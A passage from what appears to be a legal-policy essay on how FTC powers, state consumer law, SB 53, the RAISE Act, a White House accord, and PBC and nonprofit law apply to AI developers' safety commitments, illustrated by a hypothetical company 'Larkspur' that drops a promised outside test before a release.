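In its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024), the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to use this power to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry began in the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the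 agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

These inquiries show that the FTC thinks its existing power may cover what developers say about safety. A subpoena only demands information, so the inquiries do not show that either company deceived anyone. They also leave open the most important question for a company with a mission, which is how specific a safety promise must be before breaking it becomes deceptive.

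The FTC's power also depends partly on legal form. Its statute covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members', so a genuine charity is mostly outside it. The agency can investigate OpenAI Group, but might not be able to act against the OpenAI Foundation. State laws often reach further. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued both organisations and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), four times the amount available to California.

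California's Unfair Competition Law is flexible enough that four advocacy groups have used it against developers with different legal forms. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names two PBCs, a nonprofit, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups open by quoting the companies' own warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", rather than by accusing them of lying about the dangers. They argue that the companies are right and so must stop.

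This claim is much more ambitious than one of deception, and a court may never reach it. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. That requirement is hard for an advocacy group to meet, but it doesn't apply to Bonta. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that he said in September his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

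### The White House accord

The federal government has also obtained promises without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline applies to both PBCs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and ordinary corporations (Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors before some of the standards for the audits are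 settled.

If the companies meet the deadline, the accord will bring in outside auditors three years before California's abandoned requirement would have. But a voluntary commitment has no penalty of its own, and a later president could lose interest in it. Consumer law may give the commitment some force. If Meta told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when no auditor had, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive.

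### One weakened policy under each regime

Suppose Larkspur, still a large PBC, has published a framework promising outside testing of every model. A week before a release, its board deletes the promise and cancels the test. It posts the new framework the same day, with a paragraph about competition. The table shows the legal consequences, and what nonprofit law would add if a charity controlled Larkspur.

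| Regime | What Larkspur must do | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Justify the change within 30 days; disclose by the release date how far outsiders helped to assess the model | California's attorney general | None if it does both; otherwise up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | New York's attorney general | None if it does both; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million |
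| Entity-based regulation | Whatever the statute requires, which could include an inspection | A regulator | Depends on the statute |
| Federal consumer law | Stop advertising the test | FTC | An order, with penalties for breaking it |
| California consumer law | Stop advertising the test | Attorney general, some other public lawyers, and private plaintiffs who lost money | Court orders; $2,500 per violation in public suits |
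| White House accord | Keep its safety team and auditor, if it signed | Nobody, in law | Bad publicity |
| PBC law | Show that the board made an informed, disinterested choice that a sensible person could approve | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Perhaps a court order; rarely damages |
| Nonprofit law, if a charity controlled it | The charity's directors must use their control to serve its purpose | Attorney general | Court orders, if the state can prove a breach |

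Larkspur can probably release the model under every existing law in the table. If it had kept the promise in its framework and quietly skipped the test, the attorney general would have had a simple case under SB 53. Because it changed the promise openly, it only has to write a paragraph justifying the change. PBC law probably wouldn't prevent the release either, because a sensible person might accept the argument about competition.

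Nonprofit law could make a difference if the charity had powers like those in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California. The charity's safety committee could then halt the release, and Larkspur's directors would have to ignore the lost sales when deciding. But those powers come from an agreement with one company. A legislature that wanted an outside test before every dangerous release could require one from all large developers.

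The regimes differ more if control of Larkspur changes, for example if the charity plans to sell its controlling shares to an investor who dislikes delays. SB 53 doesn't require Larkspur to get anyone's approval. New York would receive an updated ownership statement, and the FTC would have no obvious grounds for complaint unless someone misled customers about the sale. Only charity law would let an attorney general review the sale's effect on the charity's assets and mission, and a form-based duty could strengthen that review by requiring the state's consent.

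Even if Larkspur had no parent charity, a form-based duty could require it to announce in advance any vote to delete the public benefit from its charter. Customers and employees who had relied on that promise could then respond before the company removed it.
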